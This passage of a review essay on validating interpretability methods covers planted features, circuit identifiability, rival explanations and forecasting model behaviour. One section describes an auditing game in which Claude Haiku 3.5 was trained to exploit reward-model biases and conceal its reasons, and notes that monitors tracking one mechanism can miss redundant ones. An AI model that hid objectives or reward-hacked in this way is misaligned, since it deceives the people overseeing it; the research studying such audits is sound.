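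His figures also help interpret the near-ties between trained and random features. On another autoencoder for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, a difference between two single runs was reliable only if it was at least 0.035 on the older probing test, or 0.016 on average label scores. The probing gap of 0.72 to 0.69 could therefore be noise in a single run, but the gap of 0.90 to 0.87 in label scores probably isn't. Van der Ben and colleagues found the scores of individual features unstable, but average scores can still be steady because errors partly cancel out over many features.

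### Data with known features

To test feature recovery directly, Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built artificial activations by adding up about 20 of them at a time. As in real models, some features were common and others very rare. They then trained four types of autoencoder, each with exactly 3,200 features and the right number active at once.

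All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the 3,200 true features, and nearly all of these were among the most common. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another type recovered only 3 of the 3,200. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from features that are not the true ones.

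It is hard to say how far these percentages apply to real models. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic data would only be harder, since features in real models are correlated. But random directions overlap almost five times as much in their 100-dimensional data as in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, which makes it harder to tell which directions are active in their data.

They also conclude that TopK's success is an artefact of the artificial data, because partly random versions of TopK scored nearly as well as trained ones on Gemma. But by their own argument, those scores can't show whether an autoencoder has found the true features, so the scores can't show that TopK failed to find them.

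### Planted circuits and hidden objectives

For circuits, researchers can compile a program into a network's weights, so that they know which parts carry out each step. Shi and colleagues tested two compiled circuits, and both passed all of their strict tests, which shows that the tests can be passed. The result is less informative about searching for circuits, because a compiled network does only one well-defined task, unlike a language model, which does thousands at once.

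An *auditing game* is closer to practical use. One team trains a model to have a hidden objective, and an investigator tries to discover it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that an earlier team had trained to exploit errors in its reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. The earlier team first trained the model on invented documents about an Oxford study that supposedly listed 52 biases shared by all reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. The team then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide its reasons.

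The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that had no information about the original experiment. To win, it had to establish in its report that the model had learned of these biases as a documented phenomenon; noticing the chocolate was not enough.

Agents that could read text decoded by a natural language autoencoder sometimes succeeded without access to the training data, and decoded text also raised the success rate of agents that could search all of that data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in either case. They revealed individual quirks, including a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. Decoded text did not help agents that could search only the early training data, because they could find the invented documents almost at once by searching for "reward model". Decoded text also didn't significantly increase the number of quirks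 that agents found.

This success is less impressive for two reasons. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose the layer to decode partly because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. Text decoded from a later layer did not mention reward models, and an investigator of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The verbalizer, which writes the text, also began as a copy of the model with the hidden objective. It had therefore already learned the content of the Oxford documents and might mention them even if the activation contains nothing about them. Running the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Claude Haiku 3.5 would help show how much of the text comes from the activation.

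An auditing game also needs a null model, which has no planted objective, because finding planted objectives doesn't show how often an audit reports one that isn't there. Suppose an audit finds 60% of hidden objectives but also reports a hidden objective in 10% of models that have none. If 5 of 100 models have a hidden objective, the audit will produce about 3 correct reports and 9.5 false ones, so only 24% of its reports will be right.

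### From planted cases to natural ones

When a method misses a planted mechanism, its users can't dismiss the failure by saying that nobody knows the right answer. The failure is most serious when the planted case is easier than a natural one. The poor recovery of equally common artificial features is therefore worrying, although the low number of dimensions may explain it.

A method that finds something planted in a model may still miss an objective that emerges by itself during training. People plant things they can describe, usually in one place or through one set of documents. An emergent objective may have no name, no single source and no clear boundary, and the investigator won't know that there is anything to find. In the auditing game, by contrast, the agent had instructions to look for the root cause of the model's misalignment.

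Results may not even carry over from one artificial system to another. Chanin measured how well Spurious Correlation Removal tracked the true quality of autoencoders on several variations of his artificial data. The correlation ranged from 0.90, which alone would have made the measure look excellent, to −0.10. Part of that spread may be noise, since he ran each variation only once.

Researchers can make planted tests more informative by varying what they plant and how they plant it, and by including models with nothing planted. The people who choose the layer and the settings should not know what, if anything, was planted in each model. A natural case can also serve as a check if its cause is later found independently. Claude Opus 4.6's Russian answers come close to meeting this condition. Researchers found the half-translated training examples behind them, but the decoded text had prompted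 the search, so the finding was not fully independent.

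## When rival explanations pass the same tests

A method can report nothing in null models, recover planted mechanisms, and still give two researchers different explanations of the same model that both pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call explanations *identifiable* if only one can meet a given set of standards. The term comes from statistics. If all we know about two numbers is that they add up to 10, we cannot identify them, and measuring the sum again won't help.

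### Thin evidence and redundant mechanisms

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes of this problem. One is *underspecification*, where there is too little evidence to choose between the explanations. The neuron that might stand for "doctor" or "male" is an example, because every doctor in the training data is a man.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a less obvious case in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model that had to pick a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's lead for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held on new questions. It fits two explanations. The selected neurons could carry information about the capital, or they could supply a constant signal that the model needs whatever the answer is.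 Yavuz also replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, and almost nothing changed. The neurons have nearly the same activations on every question, so the second explanation seems right.

In *overdetermination*, the network itself contains several sufficient mechanisms, such as the two routes that a completeness test can reveal. Suppose parts A and B both detect a repeated name, and the model answers correctly if either of them works. One researcher reports A as the circuit and another reports B. Both circuits are faithful and neither can be made smaller, so a preference for simple explanations does not help choose between them. Researchers will discover that the full explanation is "A or B" only if they remove both parts together. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends restricting the kinds of explanation researchers accept when evidence is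 thin, and using more targeted interventions when mechanisms are redundant.

### Listing every explanation of a small network

Nobody can list every possible explanation of a language model, so Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

The researchers first searched the network for circuits and found 85 subsets that computed XOR perfectly when run alone. They then listed the ways of reading each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that matched the algorithms' steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including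 some for each algorithm.

One neuron can have several readings. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0.3 as "on", and AND if we set the limit at 0.7. Both readings leave out that the activation rises with the number of inputs that are 1. Some of the 45,500 readings may likewise be partial descriptions that look like rivals only because each neuron had to be read as a yes-or-no gate.

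The count may also include circuits that differ only in parts that do nothing. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that adding a variable that does not affect the output turns one faithful circuit into another. Accepting only the smallest circuits would rule this out, but finding the smallest circuit in a large model is computationally intractable. In Méloux and colleagues' small networks, preferring sparse circuits still left more than one explanation.

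The number of rival explanations grew quickly with network size. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had just one circuit reading. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of rival explanations, but the improvement levelled off after four tasks. It is hard to say what this implies for language models, which do far more tasks but also have far more parts.

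### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Researchers who match a network to an algorithm need an *alignment map*, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. The map is usually linear and might, for example, treat one direction in activation space as the sum of two numbers. But the theory of causal abstraction behind these tests does not require linear maps, and there is evidence that models store some information in more complicated ways.

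Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without a limit on the map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, so the test cannot distinguish between rival algorithms. The proof relies on a few assumptions, mainly that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, and that at every layer some activation leads to each possible output.

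If activations preserve all the information in the inputs, a sufficiently complex map can recover those inputs, compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and supply an activation that makes the network give that answer. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to produce the output the map selects.

In practice, a flexible map can fit an algorithm to a network that cannot do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested whether Pythia models with random weights choose between two names by the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, interchange interventions agreed with this algorithm 100% of the time. For the largest model they used, such a map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A linear map was nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained.

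The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. In an experiment on a small network, one of three algorithms never exceeded about 50% accuracy, even with the flexible map. More importantly, when Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names it had not been trained on, its accuracy was low. This was a severe test of the map, unlike the original test, which reused the training names.

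Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be. They suggest using linear maps when there is reason to think the model stores the information linearly. Researchers who do this should list linearity among their assumptions and test the same type of map on a random network as a null model.

### Two explanations of how networks combine shuffles

In one well-known case, two teams published different explanations of the same kind of network. The network takes two shuffles of five cards and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. The 120 possible shuffles form a mathematical *group*.

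In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network converts both shuffles into matrices, which are grids of numbers, multiplies them, and picks the shuffle that fits the product. This would work because mathematicians can assign a matrix to each shuffle so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. They supported this explanation with an analysis of the weights and ablations.

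Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same type of network and concluded that it sorts shuffles into sets called *cosets*, such as all the shuffles that send card 1 to place 5. In their account, each neuron adds one number for the left shuffle and one for the right, and the two cancel only if the combined shuffle belongs to the neuron's set. For example, 2 and −2 would mean that the combined shuffle sends card 1 to place 5, while 4 and −2 would mean that it does not. With five cards and five places, 25 such facts are enough to identify any shuffle. Stander and colleagues reported reaching "completely different conclusions" from the earlier team.

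Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both descriptions fitted every network they examined. The numbers in each neuron come from one kind of matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues had said, and are roughly constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had said. Wu and colleagues connected the two properties through a structure in which the matrices rearrange a small set of points in space, in the simplest case just as the shuffle moves the five cards. A neuron's numbers have this structure exactly when they have both properties.

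So the earlier accounts differed mainly in what they left unexplained. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the neurons multiply matrices, and Stander and colleagues had not explained why the network uses particular numbers when many others would also cancel at the right times.

The new account also explains a puzzling result from Chughtai and colleagues, whose networks learned one type of four-by-four matrix much more often than another type of the same size. According to Wu and colleagues, the common type acts on a set of 5 points and needs at least 25 neurons, while the rare type acts on at least 10 points and needs 100. This is good evidence for the account, though it explains a known result rather than predicting a new one.

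Stander and colleagues had tested their coset account with a series of interventions, but when Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network that could not be using cosets in the proposed way, the results pointed in the same direction. Wu and colleagues therefore used each explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for 100 trained networks. The coset account guaranteed 0% for every network, while the new one guaranteed 50.4% on average, with most guarantees close to either 100% or 0%. The zeros do not refute the coset account, since Wu and colleagues may have been too pessimistic in turning it into a proof. They also claim to understand only about half of their own networks.

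Lan and colleagues use this dispute to argue for auditing standards, since both of the conflicting papers had passed peer review. The dispute is also fairly encouraging, because the networks were simple enough for a third team to find what the first two had missed. A later theoretical paper, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), cites all three teams' work as showing that the mathematics of such matrices is useful for describing these circuits.

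### Rival circuits in language models

Researchers can deliberately search for rival explanations of a language model's behavior. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a circuit in GPT-2 for the indirect object identification task, then found a second by searching again with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. Both circuits chose the right name every time. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96, or 4.1% of all the connections in either circuit. After 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

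Chen and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this. Each connection adds a little to the output, and there are so many ways to choose a thousand connections from 32,000 that different choices will often add up to nearly the same result. They conclude that a circuit is one valid mechanism among many, and that researchers should stop calling it *the* mechanism.

This may go too far, because Chen and colleagues ran each circuit with all other connections set to zero, which shows that the circuit can do the task but not that the intact model does it that way. A search with so many connections to choose from might assemble a route that the model hardly uses. An older search method, which fills the removed connections with activations from other sentences, gave more consistent circuits, with 174 connections in common out of 608. Chen and colleagues' circuits also had 11 connections in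 common. With only those 11, the model chose the right name over 90% of the time, and with only three of them it did so 86.7% of the time. When Chen and colleagues banned those three, they could no longer find a circuit that did the whole task well, although they could find circuits for each order of the names separately.

Yavuz looked for rival explanations among much smaller groups of neurons, starting from a demonstration in Cammarata's essay. There, removing 18 neurons made a large model answer a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz selected groups of 12 neurons in three smaller models, rather than testing those 18, and tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. Each trial replaced the neurons' activations with those from an easier question whose answer was the wrong name. Replacing the full group's activations made the model prefer the wrong name on 28 riddles.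 On 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do the same.

Such alternatives were more common when the model was unsure. They existed for 13 of the 15 riddles on which it favored the right answer by a small margin, but for only 4 of the 13 on which the margin was large. Yavuz chose the dividing line between small and large margins after seeing some of the results, so this finding needs a new test. The pattern is plausible, though, because many small changes can switch the answer of a model that is nearly undecided.

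### One circuit search, run 15,840 ways

Chen and colleagues went looking for different circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity*, a preregistered study that Ajay Pravin Mahale published in August 2026, asks how often analysts would disagree without trying to. It used GPT-2 small and the same task, and varied seven choices:

- the search method
- the type of ablation
- the source of replacement activations
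- the measure of the circuit's quality
- the threshold for keeping connections
- the wording of the prompts
- the random sample of prompts

Every option came from published software. Mahale planned 18,480 combinations, but one of the seven search methods crashed on the software's own standard task, which left 15,840. No circuit passed the threshold in 8,279 of these, and the other 7,561 each produced a claim.

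A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where the model does the work and how widely it is spread, such as "early layers, distributed" or "late layers, sparse". Nine different statements appeared. The *flip rate* is the chance that two randomly chosen analyses give different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where N is the number of analyses and n_c is the number that gave statement c. Suppose ten analysts split six to four. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to pick one analyst and then another. In 6 × 5 + 4 × 3 = 42 of them, the two agree, so the flip rate is 1 − 42/90 = 0.53.

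The flip rate for the 7,561 claims was 73.2%, above the 20% threshold that Mahale had set in advance for counting them as unstable. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", made up 41.1% of the total, and the next, "late layers, sparse", which contradicts it about where the computation happens, made up 28.5%. Holding the measure of quality fixed, the most influential of the seven choices, still left a flip rate of 59.4%. Holding the random sample of prompts fixed made almost no difference, so the disagreement comes mainly from analysts' decisions, not chance.

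### Circuit size and the comparison with random circuits

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits with the same number of connections, the flip rate fell to 27.1%, which is still above the preregistered limit.

Size also distorts the comparison with random circuits, which Mahale drew to match the sizes of the real ones:

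| Flip rate | Discovered circuits | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes together | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Same size, full statement | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Same size, layers only | 27.1% | 38.2% |

When circuit size is fixed, the discovered circuits are clearly more stable than random ones, which suggests that they contain real information about the model. They look less stable in the first row, where size isn't fixed, because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every part of the model and so always produces the same statement.

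The 27.1% figure has a similar weakness. All the discovered circuits with 5,000 or more connections also gave a single statement, and they make up over a third of the total. If we leave them out, Mahale's figures imply that about 45% of same-size pairs disagree.

The smallest circuits are a more serious problem. They chose the right name about 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing, and about a third of the claims come from circuits with only ten connections. Such small circuits were included because a circuit had to pass only one of four quality measures. One of these, based on how much damage removing the circuit does, rejected just 13 of 3,960 cases. Many of the conflicting claims therefore come from circuits that would fail an ordinary faithfulness test. The study shows that published methods allow analysts to reach contradictory conclusions, but not that 73% of well-tested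 circuits contradict each other.

### When is a claim stable enough to file?

Mahale's practical concern is the technical documentation that EU law requires for some AI systems. An explanation in such a file is of little use if a second competent analyst would have written something incompatible. He proposes that a claim is stable enough to file if

π* ≥ 1 − α,

where π* is the share of analyses that give the commonest claim and α is the disagreement that the regulator is willing to tolerate. At a tolerance of 20%, the commonest claim needs a share of at least 80%. The ten analysts reach only 60% and would fail, as does the study's 41.1%. The simplest statement Mahale tried, which had only two possible versions, reached 72.9%.

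This rule saves regulators from having to decide which method is correct. The company lists the defensible options, gives a published source for each, and reports how many give the same answer. But the result depends on the list. Suppose the company adds ten slight variations of the method that most of the ten analysts used, and all the variations give the majority's answer. The share rises from 6 in 10 to 16 in 20, or 80%, and the claim passes without any new evidence. Someone other than the company would therefore have to approve the list. The rule also measures only agreement, so a vague claim such as "the model uses information from several layers" would pass easily.

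Mahale's results cover one model and one task. A repetition on Pythia-160m, again preregistered, had not yet run when the study appeared.

### Different circuits may do the same computation

Two circuits can have different connections and still work in the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a copying task, in which a model sees "A B C D", then some other words, then "A B C", and should continue with "D". They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others.

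Makou and colleagues found evidence that the models don't use a special mechanism to copy rare words, even though the circuits for rare words looked different from those for common words and were larger. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also swapped internal activations between common and rare words and found them interchangeable.

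A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests would have detected a real difference. To check, the researchers trained small models to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from memory after another. In the six models that demonstrably used different parts for the two rules, the same tests detected the difference. The tests could still miss very small effects or differences within a single component.

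Mahale replies that his circuits are not interchangeable. Two of them were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts, hardly more than expected by chance given their accuracy (kappa of 0.015). But kappa mostly shows whether two circuits make the same mistakes. If two circuits are each right on 95% of prompts and their errors are unrelated, they agree on about 90% of prompts and still have a kappa of 0. They could be using the same mechanism whenever they are right. Makou and colleagues' approach, which tries each circuit's connections under the other's conditions and swaps activations, is a better way to test whether circuits are interchangeable.

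Chen and colleagues' circuits are also a harder case for Makou and colleagues, because the core those circuits shared shrank as the search continued. Whether one computation lies behind many circuits probably depends on the task and on how researchers search. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes to reduce the dependence on how researchers search by guaranteeing that a circuit will stay the same when someone swaps the examples used to find it. Makou and colleagues suggest the simpler precaution of repeating the search and keeping only the connections that most runs select.

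### Agreement at a higher level

Researchers who disagree about connections might still agree on a more general description. This happened with the shuffles, where both teams turned out to have described the same structure. Mahale's study offers less support, since analysts who said only whether the computation happens in early, middle or late layers still disagreed 57.3% of the time. But his statements are mainly about where the computation happens. They don't cover, for example, whether the model looks for a repeated name, and the same analysts might have agreed on that.

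More general claims are easier to agree on partly because they rule out less. "The model chooses the name that appears only once" fits every circuit for this task, but it only describes the behaviour the circuits were supposed to explain. The claim that early heads pass on the position of the repeated name, instead of the name itself, could apply to many circuits, and an intervention could still contradict it.

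### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues discuss the possibility that it does not matter if rival explanations pass the same tests. Physicists, for example, have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and they use whichever is more convenient. On this pragmatic view, an explanation of a model is good enough if it helps people predict or control the model, even if another would do equally well.

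Unlike the two formulations of mechanics, rival circuits usually imply different results for some experiment, so the choice between them matters. In the example with parts A and B, the explanation "A detects the repeated name" correctly predicts that the model will work with A alone, but wrongly predicts that it will fail without A. The explanation is useful for understanding how the model can produce the behaviour, but someone who relies on it to prevent the behaviour will switch off only A, and B will still produce it. A monitor that tracks only A will also miss the behaviour whenever B produces it alone. To show that a model cannot do something, researchers need an explanation that covers every mechanism that could do it.

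## Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Two explanations that fit every input researchers have tried may give different predictions for a new one. For example, GPT-2 small might complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" because it chooses the name that appears only once, or because it chooses the first name. Adding "Mary was tired" before the last clause makes both names appear twice. The model should then be unsure under the first explanation but still write "Mary" under the second.

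Most tests of circuits predict the effect of an intervention rather than the model's output on a new input. Researchers need the weights to intervene, and the intervention may put the model into a state that no ordinary sentence produces. A prediction about a new input avoids both problems. Anyone who can run the model can type in the sentence and compare the output with the prediction, even if they can't see the activations. They only have to know which version of the model they are using, and repeat the run if the output varies. But the output depends on the whole model, so a correct prediction is weaker evidence about which part produced it.

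Lee and colleagues use "prediction" in the scientific sense of a statement about what will happen under given conditions, rather than the usual machine learning sense of a model's output. In their example, nobody has yet noticed gender bias in machine translation. A researcher who finds that a model's representations of professions and gender are entangled could forecast errors on sentences about women doctors before seeing any. The researcher would first have to choose a measure of entanglement, since different measures would lead to forecasts of different failures.

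*Position* (2026), a paper that urges researchers to study how models train, recommends choosing new inputs on which the proposed mechanism should still work but competing shortcuts should fail. Safety researchers are particularly interested in such inputs. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), an Anthropic study first published in 2024, describes the hope that interpretability could show whether a model that seems safe in training will also be safe in use. That requires explanations to hold on inputs unlike the ones that produced them. Encouragingly, features learned only from text also responded to matching images, though the study calls this evidence very preliminary.

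### Two rules that fit the same brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, created a case where a model's behaviour on familiar inputs could not reveal what it would do on new ones. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fitted all the training strings. One requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires proper nesting, with no closing bracket before its partner.

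| String | Equal numbers? | Properly nested? | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | yes | yes | training |
| `()))` | no | no | training |
| `())(` | yes | no | test only |

The models had one to three layers and differed in their training settings and random starting points. All reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On 1,000 strings of the third kind, some models followed the counting rule almost perfectly and others mostly followed the nesting rule. Another 18 models, all single-layer, classified these strings by their first bracket alone. They can't have done this on familiar strings, because it would have mislabelled a quarter of them.

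Li and colleagues tried to predict which rule a model would follow by looking at where its attention heads attend at the end of a familiar string. In `()))`, the third and fourth positions violate proper nesting because more brackets have closed than opened by then. A head that gives 0.1 of its attention to each of the first two brackets and 0.4 to each of the last two separates violations from the rest, as does a head with the opposite preference. Li and colleagues counted a head as hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. They expected models with such heads to follow the nesting rule.

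Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the unfamiliar strings, as the nesting rule requires. Of all the models that rejected most of these strings, 68% had a hierarchical head. Li and colleagues also tested forecasts on held-out models. The scores below give the chance that a randomly chosen nesting model ranks above a randomly chosen non-nesting model, so guessing scores 0.5.

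| Basis of the forecast | Random held-out models | Models with unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

In the first column, the best forecaster used each model's size and training settings, and the results of other models with the same settings, without looking inside any model. Without those other results, the settings were almost useless, while the attention patterns kept much of their predictive value. The scores in the first column are also inflated for all three methods, because a third of the models had only one layer, and none of those learned the nesting rule or had a hierarchical head.

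### Heads that work against the rule they predict

A natural explanation of these results is that hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule. Li and colleagues tested this by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. They distinguished two types of hierarchical head. *Violation-detecting* heads always attend to violations. *Sign-matching* heads attend to violations if the string's last position is a violation, and to the other positions if it isn't.

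Violation-detecting heads and sign-matching heads were both more common in models that followed the nesting rule. Ablating the violation-detecting heads made models worse at nesting, but ablating the sign-matching heads made them better, so the sign-matching heads had been hindering the behaviour that their presence predicted. Ablating one head at a time gave similar but weaker results.

This contrast appears only when Li and colleagues classify the heads by behaviour on the unfamiliar strings, where a quarter of the sign-matching heads switch to attending to violations. When the heads were classified by behaviour on familiar strings, as they were for the forecasts, ablation tended to make models with either type of head worse at nesting. Many of the heads behind the forecasts may therefore have supported the rule after all.

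Testing the ablation only on familiar strings would have revealed little of this. It lowered accuracy on them by only 0.6% on average, and its effect on familiar strings correlated only weakly with its effect on unfamiliar ones (0.24). Li and colleagues suspect that backup mechanisms compensate for the ablation on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones.

They repeated the forecasting experiment with 79 larger models that turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the one in the main clause. These were always the same word in the training sentences, but they differ in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only the main-clause rule gives a correct question.

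Li and colleagues looked for heads that attend to the main-clause verb in familiar sentences, and found at least one in 59 of the 79 models. Of these 59, 76% went on to favour the main-clause rule, and they made up 85% of all the models that did. These percentages imply that about 53 models favoured the rule, so always predicting it would have been correct for 67% of models, compared with about 72% for predictions based on the heads.

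Ablating these heads barely changed the models' behaviour. The heads' name also goes beyond the evidence, because a head that attends to the main-clause verb in a training sentence is also attending to the first auxiliary. The forecast is modestly successful, but nobody has explained why.

### Forecasting errors on unfamiliar prompts

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) forecast whether a language model's answer is correct. In one multiple-choice question on their poster, the model picks the right option when the choices are labelled A, B, C and D, but the wrong one when they are labelled Alpha, Bravo, Charlie and Delta. The labels don't affect which option is correct, so a model with a sound method should pick the same one in both cases.

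Their best technique, counterfactual simulation, starts from a mechanism that earlier researchers have found. One task asks whether an item's price lies between two limits, and the model is known to store the result of that comparison at a particular location. The forecast then takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the unfamiliar prompt, for example one with prices in lira instead of dollars, and save the activation at that location.
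2. Insert it into runs on several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
3. Check whether the model now gives the same answer on these prompts as it gave on the unfamiliar one. The more often it does, the more likely the answer is to be correct.

Agreement suggests that the model is still using its usual mechanism. Huang and colleagues mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with five tasks and two kinds of change to each. The scores below work like those for the bracket models, but with correct and wrong answers instead of two groups of models. "Confidence" is based on the probability the model assigns to its own answer, and the probe uses activations at the end of the prompt.

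| Task and change | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price between limits, new currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Mary-and-John sentences, other languages | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Multiple choice, distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, reworded prompt | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on 8 of the 10 changes and raised the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. It had no such lead on familiar prompts. On the price task, the probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.91, but the probe lost most of its predictive value when the currency changed. The advantage of counterfactual simulation was also smaller where researchers understood less of the mechanism, as with multiple-choice questions on mixed subjects, for which they knew little more than how the model selects an option.

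This is less of a forecast than Li and colleagues' prediction, because the method examines the model as it processes the new prompt and also uses the model's answer. It is closer to an error detector. Half the answers in the test sets were wrong, but the model was wrong on only 9% of the prices in a new currency. When errors are that rare, a larger share of the detector's alarms would be false, as in audits for hidden objectives.

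Huang and colleagues conclude that features with a causal role are the most reliable predictors, while Li and colleagues found useful predictors that had no causal role or the opposite one. Both can be right because the studies compared different things. Huang and colleagues compared inputs to a single model, where a feature the model doesn't use may stop tracking the answer when the inputs change. Li and colleagues compared many models, and a pattern that plays no part in the behaviour can still indicate how training went. A causal role also doesn't guarantee that a feature will predict well. Huang and colleagues found some activations in early layers that strongly affected the answer but hardly predicted errors, probably because the model computes those steps correctly even when it later goes wrong.

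### A competition with hidden problems

Both studies scored forecasts on data their own authors had prepared. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf et al., 2026) proposes a public competition whose participants never see the test problems. AIMO, the AI Mathematical Olympiad, is a contest for AI systems on unpublished olympiad-level problems. In the interpretability challenge, participants receive a model, a problem it solves correctly, and a kind of change to the problem, and must forecast whether the model will still succeed after the change.

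For each problem, mathematicians write a template and a program that computes the answer, so the organisers can generate as many variants as they like. They can reword the problem, rename its variables, add typing errors or irrelevant facts, or remove a necessary condition so that no solution exists. In trials, GPT-5.2 solved one triangle problem every time in its original wording but only 60% of the time after rewording. A model counts as not robust if it fails on most of the variants, and the organisers leave out unclear cases.

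The organisers planned 150 training problems and 30 hidden ones, which would give about 240 test cases with at least eight models. Participants submit a program, which the organisers run on their own computers without an internet connection. Štefánik and colleagues tried two simple methods on a sample of validation problems, using one 8-billion-parameter model. A probe on the model's activations was right 58% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty while reasoning was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The competition's website, Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, lists a closing workshop on 11 December 2026. No results seem to have appeared yet.

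Participants could score well without understanding a mechanism, because the rules allow any signal, including signals from outside the model. They also know in advance which types of model the test contains. If one model survives changes on 80% of problems and another on 30%, a program that always answers "robust" for the first and "not robust" for the second will be right 75% of the time. It would beat both simple methods without reading a problem. Štefánik and colleagues plan to report results for each model separately, which should reveal this shortcut.

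### How much 240 cases can show

Even a fair score is uncertain, because another set of problems would give a different one. If the n test cases are independent and a method is right on a share p of them, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.69 and n = 240, the 95% margin of error is 5.9 percentage points, so a method that scores 69% on the test could easily have a true accuracy of 64% or 74%.

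But the cases are not independent. The same 30 problems appear with every model, and a method that misjudges a problem for one model will probably misjudge it for others. Each model also appears with every problem. Let a be the correlation between a method's successes on two cases that share a problem, and b the correlation for two cases that share a model. The variance then grows by a factor of

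1 + 7a + 29b,

because each case shares its problem with 7 others and its model with 29. Even modest correlations of a = 0.2 and b = 0.1 give a factor of 5.3. The 240 cases are then worth about 45 independent ones, and the margin rises to 13 points. A score of 69% would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 56% to 82%.

If the question concerns only these eight models, the last term drops out and the margin is about 9 points. Štefánik and colleagues plan to estimate the uncertainty by resampling the test cases. If they resample single cases, the margin will be too small, so they should resample whole problems, and whole models too if they want to generalise beyond these eight. Adding new problems would help more than adding variants of the same ones.

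### Designing a fair prediction test

Suppose a team explains how a translation model chooses a doctor's gender in Spanish. According to the explanation, one attention head picks up the gender from a pronoun, but only if the pronoun is close to the word "doctor". The team predicts that the model will wrongly use the masculine for women doctors when the pronoun is far away.

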